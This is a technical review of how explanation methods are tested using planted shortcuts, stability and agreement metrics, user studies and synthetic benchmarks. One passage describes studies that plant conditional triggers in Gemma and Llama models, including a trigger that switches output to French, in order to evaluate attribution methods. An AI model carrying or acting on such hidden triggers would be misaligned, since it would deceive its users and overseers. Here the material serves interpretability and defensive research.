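Planted texts made up a sixth of the training data in these tests, far more than most accidental shortcuts would. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted rarer shortcuts by replacing actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They altered 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the training set.

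They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered its accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When altered reviews made up 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor, so a rare shortcut can be strong enough for testing explanations.

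To find out how GPT-2 processed the names, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the activity of one internal component at a time with its activity for a neutral name. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, pushed the output directly towards a label when the input contained a planted name. The researchers used this finding to build an explanation method called Head-based Token Attribution. For each token, it multiplies the attention a head gives the token by the label information the head would copy from it, then adds up the products over the relevant heads.

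They tested whether planted names got higher scores than random names in the same reviews. Unlike precision at k, which only compares words within one text, this test penalises a method that highlights every name. Their own method and LIME separated the two groups of names better than integrated gradients did, and their method produced the wider gap in scores. Their method had an advantage because they had designed it around this dataset. But switching off the heads it identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, which confirms that those heads carried much of the shortcut.

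These results agree with the BERT tests, where LIME also usually beat integrated gradients. They are also consistent with the Llama test in XAI-Units, where integrated gradients assigned almost no importance to a trigger word. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the L2 norm, so their work is not evidence for or against the recommendation to use it on transformers.

Researchers have also planted combinations in more recent models to test a different kind of explanation. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examines training-data attribution, which ranks the training examples that caused a behaviour. The paper's planted trigger works only in certain prompts. The model produced the planted behaviour in 80.9% of the prompts where it should, and remained about 94% accurate when either the trigger or the right kind of prompt was missing. The earlier text tests lacked this check on lone tokens.

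That study scored attribution methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the planted examples rank first. TracIn reached 0.872 when it tracked the model's raw score for the answer and 0.481 when it tracked the loss. Removing the 10% of training examples that the better version ranked highest cut the planted behaviour to about 5%. The overall trend was the same on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The older finding that a method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method therefore extends to larger models and another type of attribution.

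*LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a high gradient score is not enough to show that an internal feature controls a model's behavior. It studies a trigger that makes language models continue in French. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, three features from a late layer ranked among the top 20 by gradient score on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. The paper uses this run to show that a late feature can help produce the French words even if changing it does not control whether the model switches to French.

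### Known shortcuts in images

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) pasted every bird cut-out onto a sky background and every dog cut-out onto a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these images told the backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the shortcut.

They compared the maps from 15 explanation methods with two kinds of ground-truth map. One assigns all the importance to the background, and the other weights the background by the importance map of the same scene without the animal. They scored each comparison by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 if they are identical.

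With the first key, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. With the second key, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad, one of the two lowest scorers with the first key, scored highest. The second key comes from explanations, so a high score shows only that removing the animal barely changes the map, which could still be wrong. The first key has the flaw that Zhou and colleagues pointed out in this design, which is that the network may also use the animal.

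*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) improved the design by adding normal models for comparison. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers marked the pre-puberty training images with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

They measured a model's reliance on the mark with a spurious score. To compute it, they took the images that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and calculated the share that the model then assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and class. The table gives the SSIM results for the hand X-rays. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the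 gradient over noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network.

| Comparison | Mark | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on marked images, with the key | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model on marked images, with the key | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
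| Normal model on marked images, with the key | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on clean images | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models on clean images | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The methods highlighted the tag moderately well but largely missed the blur. They also highlighted it in models that did not rely on it. On photographs of dogs, gradient maps from the normal model matched the tag better (0.76) than those from the spurious model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

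Guided backpropagation had the highest score for the known tag, but this is not a good reason to prefer it. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in a network's upper layers in the 2020 study, guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. A method can be insensitive to much of what a network has learned and still score well if the planted mark is conspicuous.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

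A person who suspects the hospital tag can look at explanations of tagged images, but one who doesn't may look only at clean images. To simulate the second case, the 2022 study compared the maps of spurious and normal models on clean images (the last two rows of the table). If the maps look alike, this person can't tell from them that the spurious model relies on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but these scores do not clearly support that. For three of the four methods, the similarity was weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. Two normal models trained separately might also produce different maps, and the measure includes no such baseline. The conclusion is still plausible because someone checking a single model has no second map to compare, and even a different-looking map of an untagged hand would not suggest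 that the model relies on a hospital tag.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep but not of cows, and fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the photographs. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted the animal, so someone reading the heatmap would look for something odd about the sheep.

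They argue that this is unavoidable because the square is absent from the image. That claim is too strong, because the empty corner is also an input, and Zhou and colleagues counted a missing watermark as important in their answer key. Shapley values that fill in the corner from other training images could also credit the corner, since some of those images contain the square. But a user who saw a highlighted patch of grass would still not know what was missing.

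They instead search the training data, ranking each image by how similarly it and the misclassified image would change the network's parameters. They then map the pixels in each training image that most affect this similarity. The top-ranked images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares. This result supports the 2022 conclusion about ordinary heatmaps and offers an alternative to those heatmaps for users who have the training data.

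Several recent tools look for unsuspected associations in trained models instead. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a vision model's internal activity into concepts and uses gradients to find suspicious ones, without labels for the bias. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for visual cues that mislead models combining images and language. *SPELUNKA* (2026) needs no classification task. For the query "person", it found 20 attributes, including smiling, that at least one model retrieved over 5% too often or too rarely. The researchers then checked these attributes on a second set of photographs. All three tools look for associations that arose naturally, so the number they missed is unknown. Measuring it would require planting shortcuts without telling the tool's operator.

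### Whether explanations change people's judgement

Even a heatmap that highlights the right region helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

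The median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background when participants saw gradient maps or SmoothGrad. It was 3 for both models when they saw integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps of the spurious model did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. All the participants saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how they would have rated the models without them.

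The 2022 study added a control group with no explanations. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. Only some knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Besides SmoothGrad, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-supplied concept, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

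| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants without a warning did not reject the spurious model with any of the methods, but their median rating was a point lower than the control group's, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Influence functions probably caused only general caution, since the rating was the same for both models. The only clear rejection came from participants who had a warning and used TCAV, which works only if somebody thinks to test the right concept.

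In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran an intermediate test, in which people knew that a shortcut existed but not what it was. They planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in IMDB reviews, trained BERT on the altered reviews, and asked nine graduate students to name the planted words. Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and type of word, and saw ten misclassified reviews per task. The students could also test the model on their own sentences.

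| Explanation | Planted words identified | Sentences tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlighting words within influential training reviews helped most, which fits the example of the red square. But with only nine tasks per method, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also be unfair to integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the slopes for each token, the choice that worked badly on BERT. Even with the best method, students missed more than half of the planted words, although they knew that something was wrong and roughly what to look for.

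Any heatmap might make people look more carefully, so showing that they benefit from the information in it takes more than a control group without explanations. A user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which included a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves, therefore also had a group that saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the model. Participants who saw these maps were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than those who saw no explanation.

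## Using stability and agreement between models in place of a correct answer

Analysts who work with real data have no correct answer to compare an explanation against, so many of them use easier checks. They test whether the explanation stays the same when they retrain the model or slightly change the data, and whether a different kind of model gives the same top features. Some researchers now run these checks on planted data too, where they know the correct answer and can see which errors the checks miss.

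### Three measures

Rank stability compares the order of the features in two training runs. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdⱼ² / (M(M² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks and M is the number of features. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the farm example, the permutation importances of rain, fertiliser and umbrellas are 8, 2 and 0 in the rain model and 0, 2 and 8 in the umbrella model. If retraining switches from one model to the other, ρ is −1, the worst possible score, although both sets of importances are correct.

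Sensitivity compares the scores before and after someone perturbs the data:

E = Σ|eⱼ − e′ⱼ| / Σ|eⱼ|

rESS = 1/(1 + E)

Here eⱼ and e′ⱼ are the old and new importance of feature j. An rESS of 1 means no score changed. If every score doubles, E is 1 and rESS is 0.5, even though the ranking is the same.

Agreement between two models usually means the Jaccard overlap of their top features, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists that share 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 features have overlaps of 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1, respectively. The measure ignores the features' order and sign. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines stricter versions, which count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both.

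### Two models that agree on a shortcut

In *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, Alshanti (2026) applied all three measures to logistic regressions and random forests. The details here come from the preprint's abstract and supplement. Two datasets are real and cover 569 breast tumours and 178 wines. The synthetic ones start from a clean dataset with 2,500 rows and 18 features. An "easy" spurious version adds a 19th feature that correlates with the outcome in training, and the perturbation reverses this correlation. Two harder versions use a cancelling proxy like the miswired rain gauge.

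In the table, the first number in each pair is for logistic regression and the second is for the forest. AUC here measures the models' predictions, and 0.5 is chance. The last column is the overlap expected between two random lists of five features, assuming the harder versions also have 19 features.

| Data | AUC | Rank stability | rESS | Top-five overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
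| Breast cancer | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.68, 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wine | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Clean synthetic | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.83, 0.93 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Spurious, easy | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.78, 0.84 | 0.73, 0.59 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Spurious, mild cancellation | 0.79, 0.81 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Spurious, strong cancellation | 0.54, 0.63 | – | – | 0.27 | 0.16 |

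On the easy spurious data, the two models agreed perfectly on the top five features, and the forest's ranking was more stable than on the clean data. But both models had probably learned the shortcut. Reversing the correlation changed their predictions by about 0.20 on average, while the perturbation of the clean data changed them by only 0.04 to 0.06. The supplement doesn't list the top features, but a feature with that much influence would very likely be among them for both models. Training on the same misleading data can lead both models to rely on the same shortcut, so an analyst who checked only agreement and stability would trust these explanations at least as much as those from the clean data.

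The forest's higher stability may have an arithmetical cause. Suppose a forest always ranks the same five features highest, in the same order, and ranks the other 13 at random because they are noise. Its average ρ is 0.62. Adding a sixth feature that always ranks near the top raises the average to 0.68, whether that feature is a driver or a shortcut. Rank stability over all features therefore depends heavily on how many noise columns the generator contains. Logistic regression's stability, by contrast, fell slightly.

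### When an explanation ought to change

Only the forest's rESS dropped sharply, from 0.93 to 0.59. The farm data shows why this drop may not mean the explanation failed.

Suppose umbrella sales reverse one year, with 30 sold near each dry plot and 10 near each wet one. The umbrella model is now wrong by 4 tonnes on every plot, so its average squared error is 16. Shuffling the umbrella column gives half of the plots the right number by chance and lowers the error to 8. The permutation importance of umbrellas falls from 8 to −8, while that of fertiliser stays at 2. This gives E = 16/10 = 1.6 and an rESS of 0.38. The new scores are correct because the umbrella column now makes the predictions worse, but a method that wrongly still reported 8 would get a perfect rESS.

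The rain model ignores umbrella sales, so the same reversal leaves its scores unchanged and its rESS at 1. In this example, a low rESS correctly identifies the model that relies on the shortcut. The forest's drop may have the same cause, but that depends on how Alshanti computed importance. The supplement describes the method only as "model-specific global importance". The choice of method matters because the reversal changed the two models' predictions by nearly the same amount, yet E was 0.37 for logistic regression and 0.69 for the forest.

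The breast cancer result is harder to justify. Perturbing the data changed the logistic regression's predictions by only 0.013 on average, but E was 0.46, higher than for the same kind of model on the spurious data. Reporting E alongside the change in predictions would help distinguish explanations that change with the model's behaviour from those that change when it doesn't.

Other researchers treat a change in explanations as useful information. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, use it as a sign that new data differs from the training data in a way that affects the model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies scores for explanations of language models' internal features, and finds that the top-scoring features can differ greatly between collections of text. It notes that this difference can be real, since a feature may respond to web pages but not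 to computer code.

### Low agreement when there is little to explain

Overlap fell to 0.57 under mild cancellation and 0.27 under strong cancellation. These versions show, as Alshanti intended, that the perfect agreement on the easier data was not inevitable. They are weak evidence about explanations of interactions, because the models' accuracy also fell.

Like any linear model, logistic regression learns nothing from the rain gauge with half of the wiring reversed, unless someone adds the product of the two features as a column. Without that column, any ranking it produces comes from noise. Its AUC of 0.54 under strong cancellation suggests that it had learned almost nothing. The forest's AUC was somewhat higher, at 0.63, but it had also learned little, as expected, since greedy trees have difficulty with pure interactions. If one of two top-five lists is random, the expected overlap is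 0.16 however good the other list is. The low overlap could therefore mean that the forest's explanation was right and the logistic regression had nothing to explain.

Each version was also run only five times. Under strong cancellation, the reported mean and standard deviation, 0.266 ± 0.159, fit five pairs of lists that shared 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 features. Five pairs of random lists would agree at least this well between 4% and 5% of the time, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. The result under mild cancellation, 0.571 ± 0.130, fits pairs that shared 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 features and is clearly above chance.

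The chance level also depends on the number of features, as the table's last column shows, so raw overlaps from different datasets are not comparable. The consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses together with the Jaccard overlap, corrects for this:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here r is the number of shared features, k is the length of the lists and d is the number of features to choose from. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 on average for random ones. It is 0.62 for mild cancellation and 0.19 for strong cancellation. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets drawn from a set of seven features, and found that leaving out the correction strongly affected the assessment.

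The breast cancer dataset gives better evidence of a real disagreement. Both models predicted almost perfectly, so poor learning can't explain why their overlap was only 0.17, not far above the 0.10 expected by chance. Many of the dataset's columns measure nearly the same thing, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so two accurate models can easily rely on different ones. This fits the conclusion in Alshanti's abstract that explanations can become less reliable while predictions remain good, but each explanation may still be accurate for its own model.

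### A gate that accepts only reliable runs

Alshanti also combines the measures into a reliability gate, which accepts a run only if rank stability, rESS and overlap all reach thresholds taken from the distribution of observed scores. Alshanti tested the gate on the Wine data, with proxies of varying strength and 20 random seeds for each of the two kinds of model. The supplement reports two splits of the data.

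| Split | Errors in all 40 runs | Runs accepted | Errors in accepted runs | 95% interval for the accepted runs' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18 (45%) | 7 | 0 | 0–35% |
| C | 14 (35%) | 15 | 1 | 1–30% |

The gate seems to select better runs. Picking 7 runs at random in split B would have yielded none with an error about 1% of the time, and picking 15 in split C would have yielded at most one with an error about 0.4% of the time. These calculations and the intervals treat the runs as independent, though all 40 runs in a split share the same training and test wines. The gate also rejected many runs without errors, 15 of 22 in split B and 12 of 26 in split C.

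It is unclear which of the three measures determined whether a run was accepted. In the published algorithm, rank stability has one value for each kind of model, and overlap has one value for the pair. Only rESS varies from run to run, so the gate may mostly have filtered runs by rESS. The supplement also doesn't define an error, so it is hard to say what the accepted runs got right.

### ERI-Bench and the constant explanation

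ERI-Bench, a larger benchmark, uses almost the same formula as rESS. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define an Explanation Reliability Index, ERI = 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. Different versions of the index cover noise in the input, a redundant feature, and changes to the model's parameters, the data distribution or the time step. The benchmark applies the index to brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and images.

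They acknowledge that an explanation can be perfectly stable and still useless. To show this, they compared how stable four explanations were over time with how well a linear model could predict from each one's top-ranked features.

| Explanation | Stability over time | Variance explained by its top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 87% |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 73% |
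| Average attribution for every case | 1.00 | 23% |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0% |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their table doesn't support the claim that it is necessary, since the least stable explanation was the most useful.

MCIR, a method from the same researchers, got the best score in the benchmark. It scores each feature by how much information the feature adds about the outcome once other features are known, divided by the total over all features. In the farm table, rain and umbrella sales determine each other, so neither adds anything once the other is known. Fertiliser therefore gets all the importance and rain gets none, although rain is responsible for four fifths of the variance in yield.

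The paper reports that MCIR has zero drift by construction, even when redundant features are merged, but the farm data contradicts this. Without the umbrella column, rain and fertiliser each add one bit of information about yield, so each gets half of the importance. Removing a redundant column has therefore raised rain's importance from 0 to 0.5, which is the kind of change the index is meant to penalise.

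The rankings of the established methods are hard to interpret too. For integrated gradients on the brain recordings, the main table lists 0.997 as drift under noise, where lower is better, but the appendix presents the same figure as a reliability score, where higher is better. The image results show more clearly that stability does not guarantee a correct explanation. Integrated gradients scored 0.99 for stability under noise, but its maps mainly followed edges, and deleting the highlighted pixels did not steadily lower the network's confidence.

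### Why correct rankings can be unstable

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) distinguish stability from reliability, which they define as closeness to the truth. Because the truth is rarely known, they measure stability and treat it as a prerequisite for reliability. They repeated each analysis 100 times on different training samples of real datasets. Feature rankings were less stable than the models' predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

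They also applied their tests to clustering, where results can be checked against known groups. After they reduced a breast cancer dataset to fewer dimensions, every method's clusters had an accuracy of zero but were moderately consistent from one run to the next.

Whether an explanation must be stable depends on what it is for. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If two features are interchangeable in the data, some training runs will produce models that rely more on the first and others will produce models that rely more on the second. A faithful ranking must reverse between these models, so a stable ranking must be wrong about some of them unless it leaves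 the two features tied.

In Caraker and colleagues' analysis of gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to choose gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as its correlated partner, where ρ is now the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, this is more than five times as much. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and reports ties. Averaging makes the ranking stable, but a planted shortcut can still receive high importance. If training produces the rain model and the umbrella model equally often, their average permutation importances are 4 for rain, 4 for umbrellas and 2 for fertiliser. An analyst would get this result every time, even though it assigns 40% of the importance to umbrellas, which have no effect on yield. The averages also describe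 neither model, which matters to an auditor who has to approve one of them.

### Where these measures help

Stability is most informative when the model, the data and the question all stay fixed. Many methods draw random samples, and if two runs with different seeds give different answers, at least one of them is a poor estimate. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses repeated runs of an explainer to measure how reliable its ranking is. The paper presents stability as a complement to faithfulness, and SHAP had the most stable top features on its datasets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) used two SHAP settings to explain the same model's rejection of the same loan applicant, and the two lists of top three features had nothing in common. A lender could not responsibly send either list to the applicant without finding out why they differ. If the settings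 use different background data, though, each list may be correct for a slightly different question.

Retraining is a good check for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model. If a gene ranks first in one run and fortieth in the next, the analyst should not announce it as a discovery. Averaging explanations across runs can hide such differences. *EvoXplain* (2025) retrains a model many times and tests whether the explanations form one group or several. The farm data would produce two groups, from which the analyst could infer that rain and umbrella sales are interchangeable in the records and that only new data could separate them.

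Runs also need to differ enough for their agreement to be informative. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict students' answers, lists this overlap as a limitation. It adds that a stable global ranking does not show that the explanation for an individual student is stable.

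Agreement between two kinds of model is worth reporting only if both predict well, and only alongside the agreement expected by chance. Comparing the models can then reveal an accident of one training method, such as a forest splitting on an arbitrary copy of a feature, but not a shortcut in the data that both models learned. To detect such a shortcut, a researcher has to break the planted correlation, work out how the importances of a model that uses the shortcut should change, and compare the explanation with that prediction.

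## How the design of the generator changes the verdict

A researcher who plants a correlation and then breaks it has to choose how strong to make it, how many other columns to add, and which model to train. Each choice changes the scores, and some reverse the methods' ranking, so a benchmark can favour one method even when its designer meant to be fair.

### Which way each choice pushes

| Choice | Usual effect |
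|---|---|
| Stronger correlation | Shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features in forests and networks, while conditional permutation lowers them |
| More copies of a driver | Conditional Shapley values divide the driver's credit among the copies |
| More interaction in the signal | Additive explanations miss more of it, and greedy trees may fail to learn it |
| More noise in the outcome | Models learn less or memorise the noise, so explanations move away from the generator's key |
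| More rows | Models come closer to the generator, and the inflation from shuffling shrinks |
| More irrelevant columns | Chance-level precision falls, and the total credit on noise rises |
| Features with means away from zero | A product of features gains main effects and becomes easier to find |
| A different learner | Linear models miss interactions, and forests spread credit that a single tree would concentrate |

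The number of irrelevant columns can decide the result. Suppose an explanation gives each of five drivers a score of 1 and each irrelevant column a score of 0.05. With 15 irrelevant columns, those columns receive 13% of the total credit. With 95, they receive 49%, although the explanation ranks the drivers first in both cases. A benchmark that measures the drivers' share of the credit would rate the second result much worse, while one that measures precision among the top five would give both a perfect score.

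*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) varies correlation, noise and learner in 24 datasets with two features each. Half the datasets use an XOR rule. In the other half, the outcome is the opposite of X₁, and X₂ is related to the outcome only through X₁. The table shows the impurity importances of X₁ and X₂ for this second rule without noise. The last column is the paper's answer key, rescaled to add up to 1.

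| Correlation | Decision tree | Random forest | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.91, 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Both models were always right on this data, but only the forest used X₂. The answer key sets the importance of X₂ equal to its correlation with X₁, so when the correlation is 0.9, an accurate description of the tree would fail. The forest gave X₂ some importance even when the features were unrelated, probably because each split is limited to a random subset of columns.

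The treatment of noise is a more serious problem. Ayad and colleagues flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. Whenever there is noise, their key multiplies the importances by the share of flipped labels, which makes the features twice as important at 50% as at 25%. But at 50% the labels are random, so no feature should matter. Rescaling removes the multiplier, but the key still assigns importance to features in the eight datasets (of 24) with 50% noise. The paper's finding that no method matched the key on average across all 24 rests partly on these eight.

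Under the XOR rule, a stronger correlation unexpectedly improved the importances. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the forest's accuracy rose from 85% to 100%, and its importances moved from 0.69 and 0.31 to 0.55 and 0.45, closer to the equal split in the key. The importances improved because the stronger correlation helped the forest learn the interaction.

### Where the order of the methods changes

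Liu and colleagues' benchmark, XAI-Bench, lets researchers vary one setting at a time. The table gives results for a neural network trained on a nonlinear additive outcome, with every pair of features correlated at 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates conditional Shapley values. MAPLE combines local linear models with ideas from explanation by example, and breakDown greedily picks the features with the largest effect on the output.

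| Metric | Random scores | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.127 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 |

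Three methods each rank first on at least one metric. One of them, breakDown, ranks first on monotonicity, which measures whether features with larger scores change the prediction more when features are added one at a time, but it does worse than random scores on three of the other four metrics. Monotonicity barely separates any method from random scores, so ranking first on it means little.

Faithfulness here is the correlation between a method's importance scores and the changes in the prediction when each feature in turn is replaced with a value inferred from the other features. On a linear outcome with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. Faithfulness generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at a feature correlation of 0.99.

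Part of that fall may come from the metric. As in conditional permutation, the replacement changes only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. For two features correlated at 0.99, that part has a correlation of 0.14 with the feature's value. A correct interventional explanation would therefore also get a lower faithfulness score, because the metric no longer measures the same thing as the explanation.

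The verdict also depends on the learner and the data. MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree than on the other models, while SHAP, SHAPR and LIME were fairly consistent. SHAPR had the best remove-and-retrain score in the table above, but it had the worst on a decision tree trained on simulated wine data, at 0.549 compared with 0.698 for random scores. Bastings and colleagues found similar reversals between an LSTM and BERT, and XAI-Units found them between handcrafted and trained networks.

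In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered six image datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 kinds of sign. In three datasets, the background matched the sign, with a wildlife warning placed in the countryside, for example. In the other three, the background was random. The three datasets in each group differed in how much the camera angle varied. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset and measured how much of the positive credit fell on the sign.

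Training on random backgrounds should increase the share of credit that explanations give to the sign. It did in eight of nine comparisons with KernelSHAP and in seven with Grad-CAM. For the ConvNeXt-Small network and a frontal camera, the share rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with KernelSHAP but fell from 0.59 to 0.55 with Grad-CAM. The methods also gave opposite results for which network relied more on the background. On all six datasets, KernelSHAP gave the sign more credit for ConvNeXt-Small than for the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, and Grad-CAM did the reverse.

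Changing the task had a larger effect than the planted correlation. For ConvNeXt-Small with moderate camera variation, removing the correlation raised the share by 0.02, while training on signs of a single shape raised it by 0.03 to 0.07. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to use the edge between sign and background when shape helps to identify the sign, which makes some use of the background legitimate. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes of sign to distinguish, which may explain some of the difference.

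The planted correlation was also a weak test. Networks trained on matching backgrounds lost at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds became random, so they relied on the background very little. A good explanation should therefore show only a small difference.

How images are stored as numbers can also matter. Clark and colleagues repeated their watermark experiment with inverted colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures looked the same, and the networks learned equally well, but the watermark's presence now lowered, rather than raised, the importance that GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermarked area. It still raised the importance that deconvolution and another version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave that area.

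They see the results as further evidence that visual salience drives the scores. The reversal also has a simpler explanation, at least for methods that multiply a slope by the pixel's value. A pixel with a value near zero gets almost no credit however steep the slope, and inverting the colours moves zero from black to white. Benchmark designers can guard against both effects by matching planted features to the brightness and contrast of their surroundings, as the paper advises.

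Busier backgrounds lower the scores too. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) replaced plain black backgrounds with natural images. All the methods then fell far short of the pass mark, even when the model's task required only simple reasoning. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses different backgrounds for training and testing. This removes one reason for a network to rely on the backgrounds, but the images are still cluttered.

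### Generators that share a method's assumptions

A method does best when the generator satisfies the method's assumptions. Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree when features are independent, so a generator with independent features hides the weaknesses of both. Similarly, additive explanations suit outcomes that are sums of separate effects, as three of the four kinds of outcome in XAI-Bench are. Success on those three doesn't show how a method handles interaction-driven proxies.

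The ground truth can also share a method's assumptions. The "true" Shapley values in XAI-Bench are conditional by default, and SHAPR estimates conditional values. Its correlation of 0.93 with them shows that its estimates are good, but SHAP's correlation is lower, at 0.81, partly because SHAP estimates a different quantity.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a method together with a benchmark for it. The method starts from the slopes g of the model's output at each of the n training rows and averages their products into a matrix:

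M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ

M records the directions in which the output usually changes. The method discards the weak directions, which leaves M_K, and scores feature j in a given row as

eⱼ = (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ) · (g M_K)ⱼ

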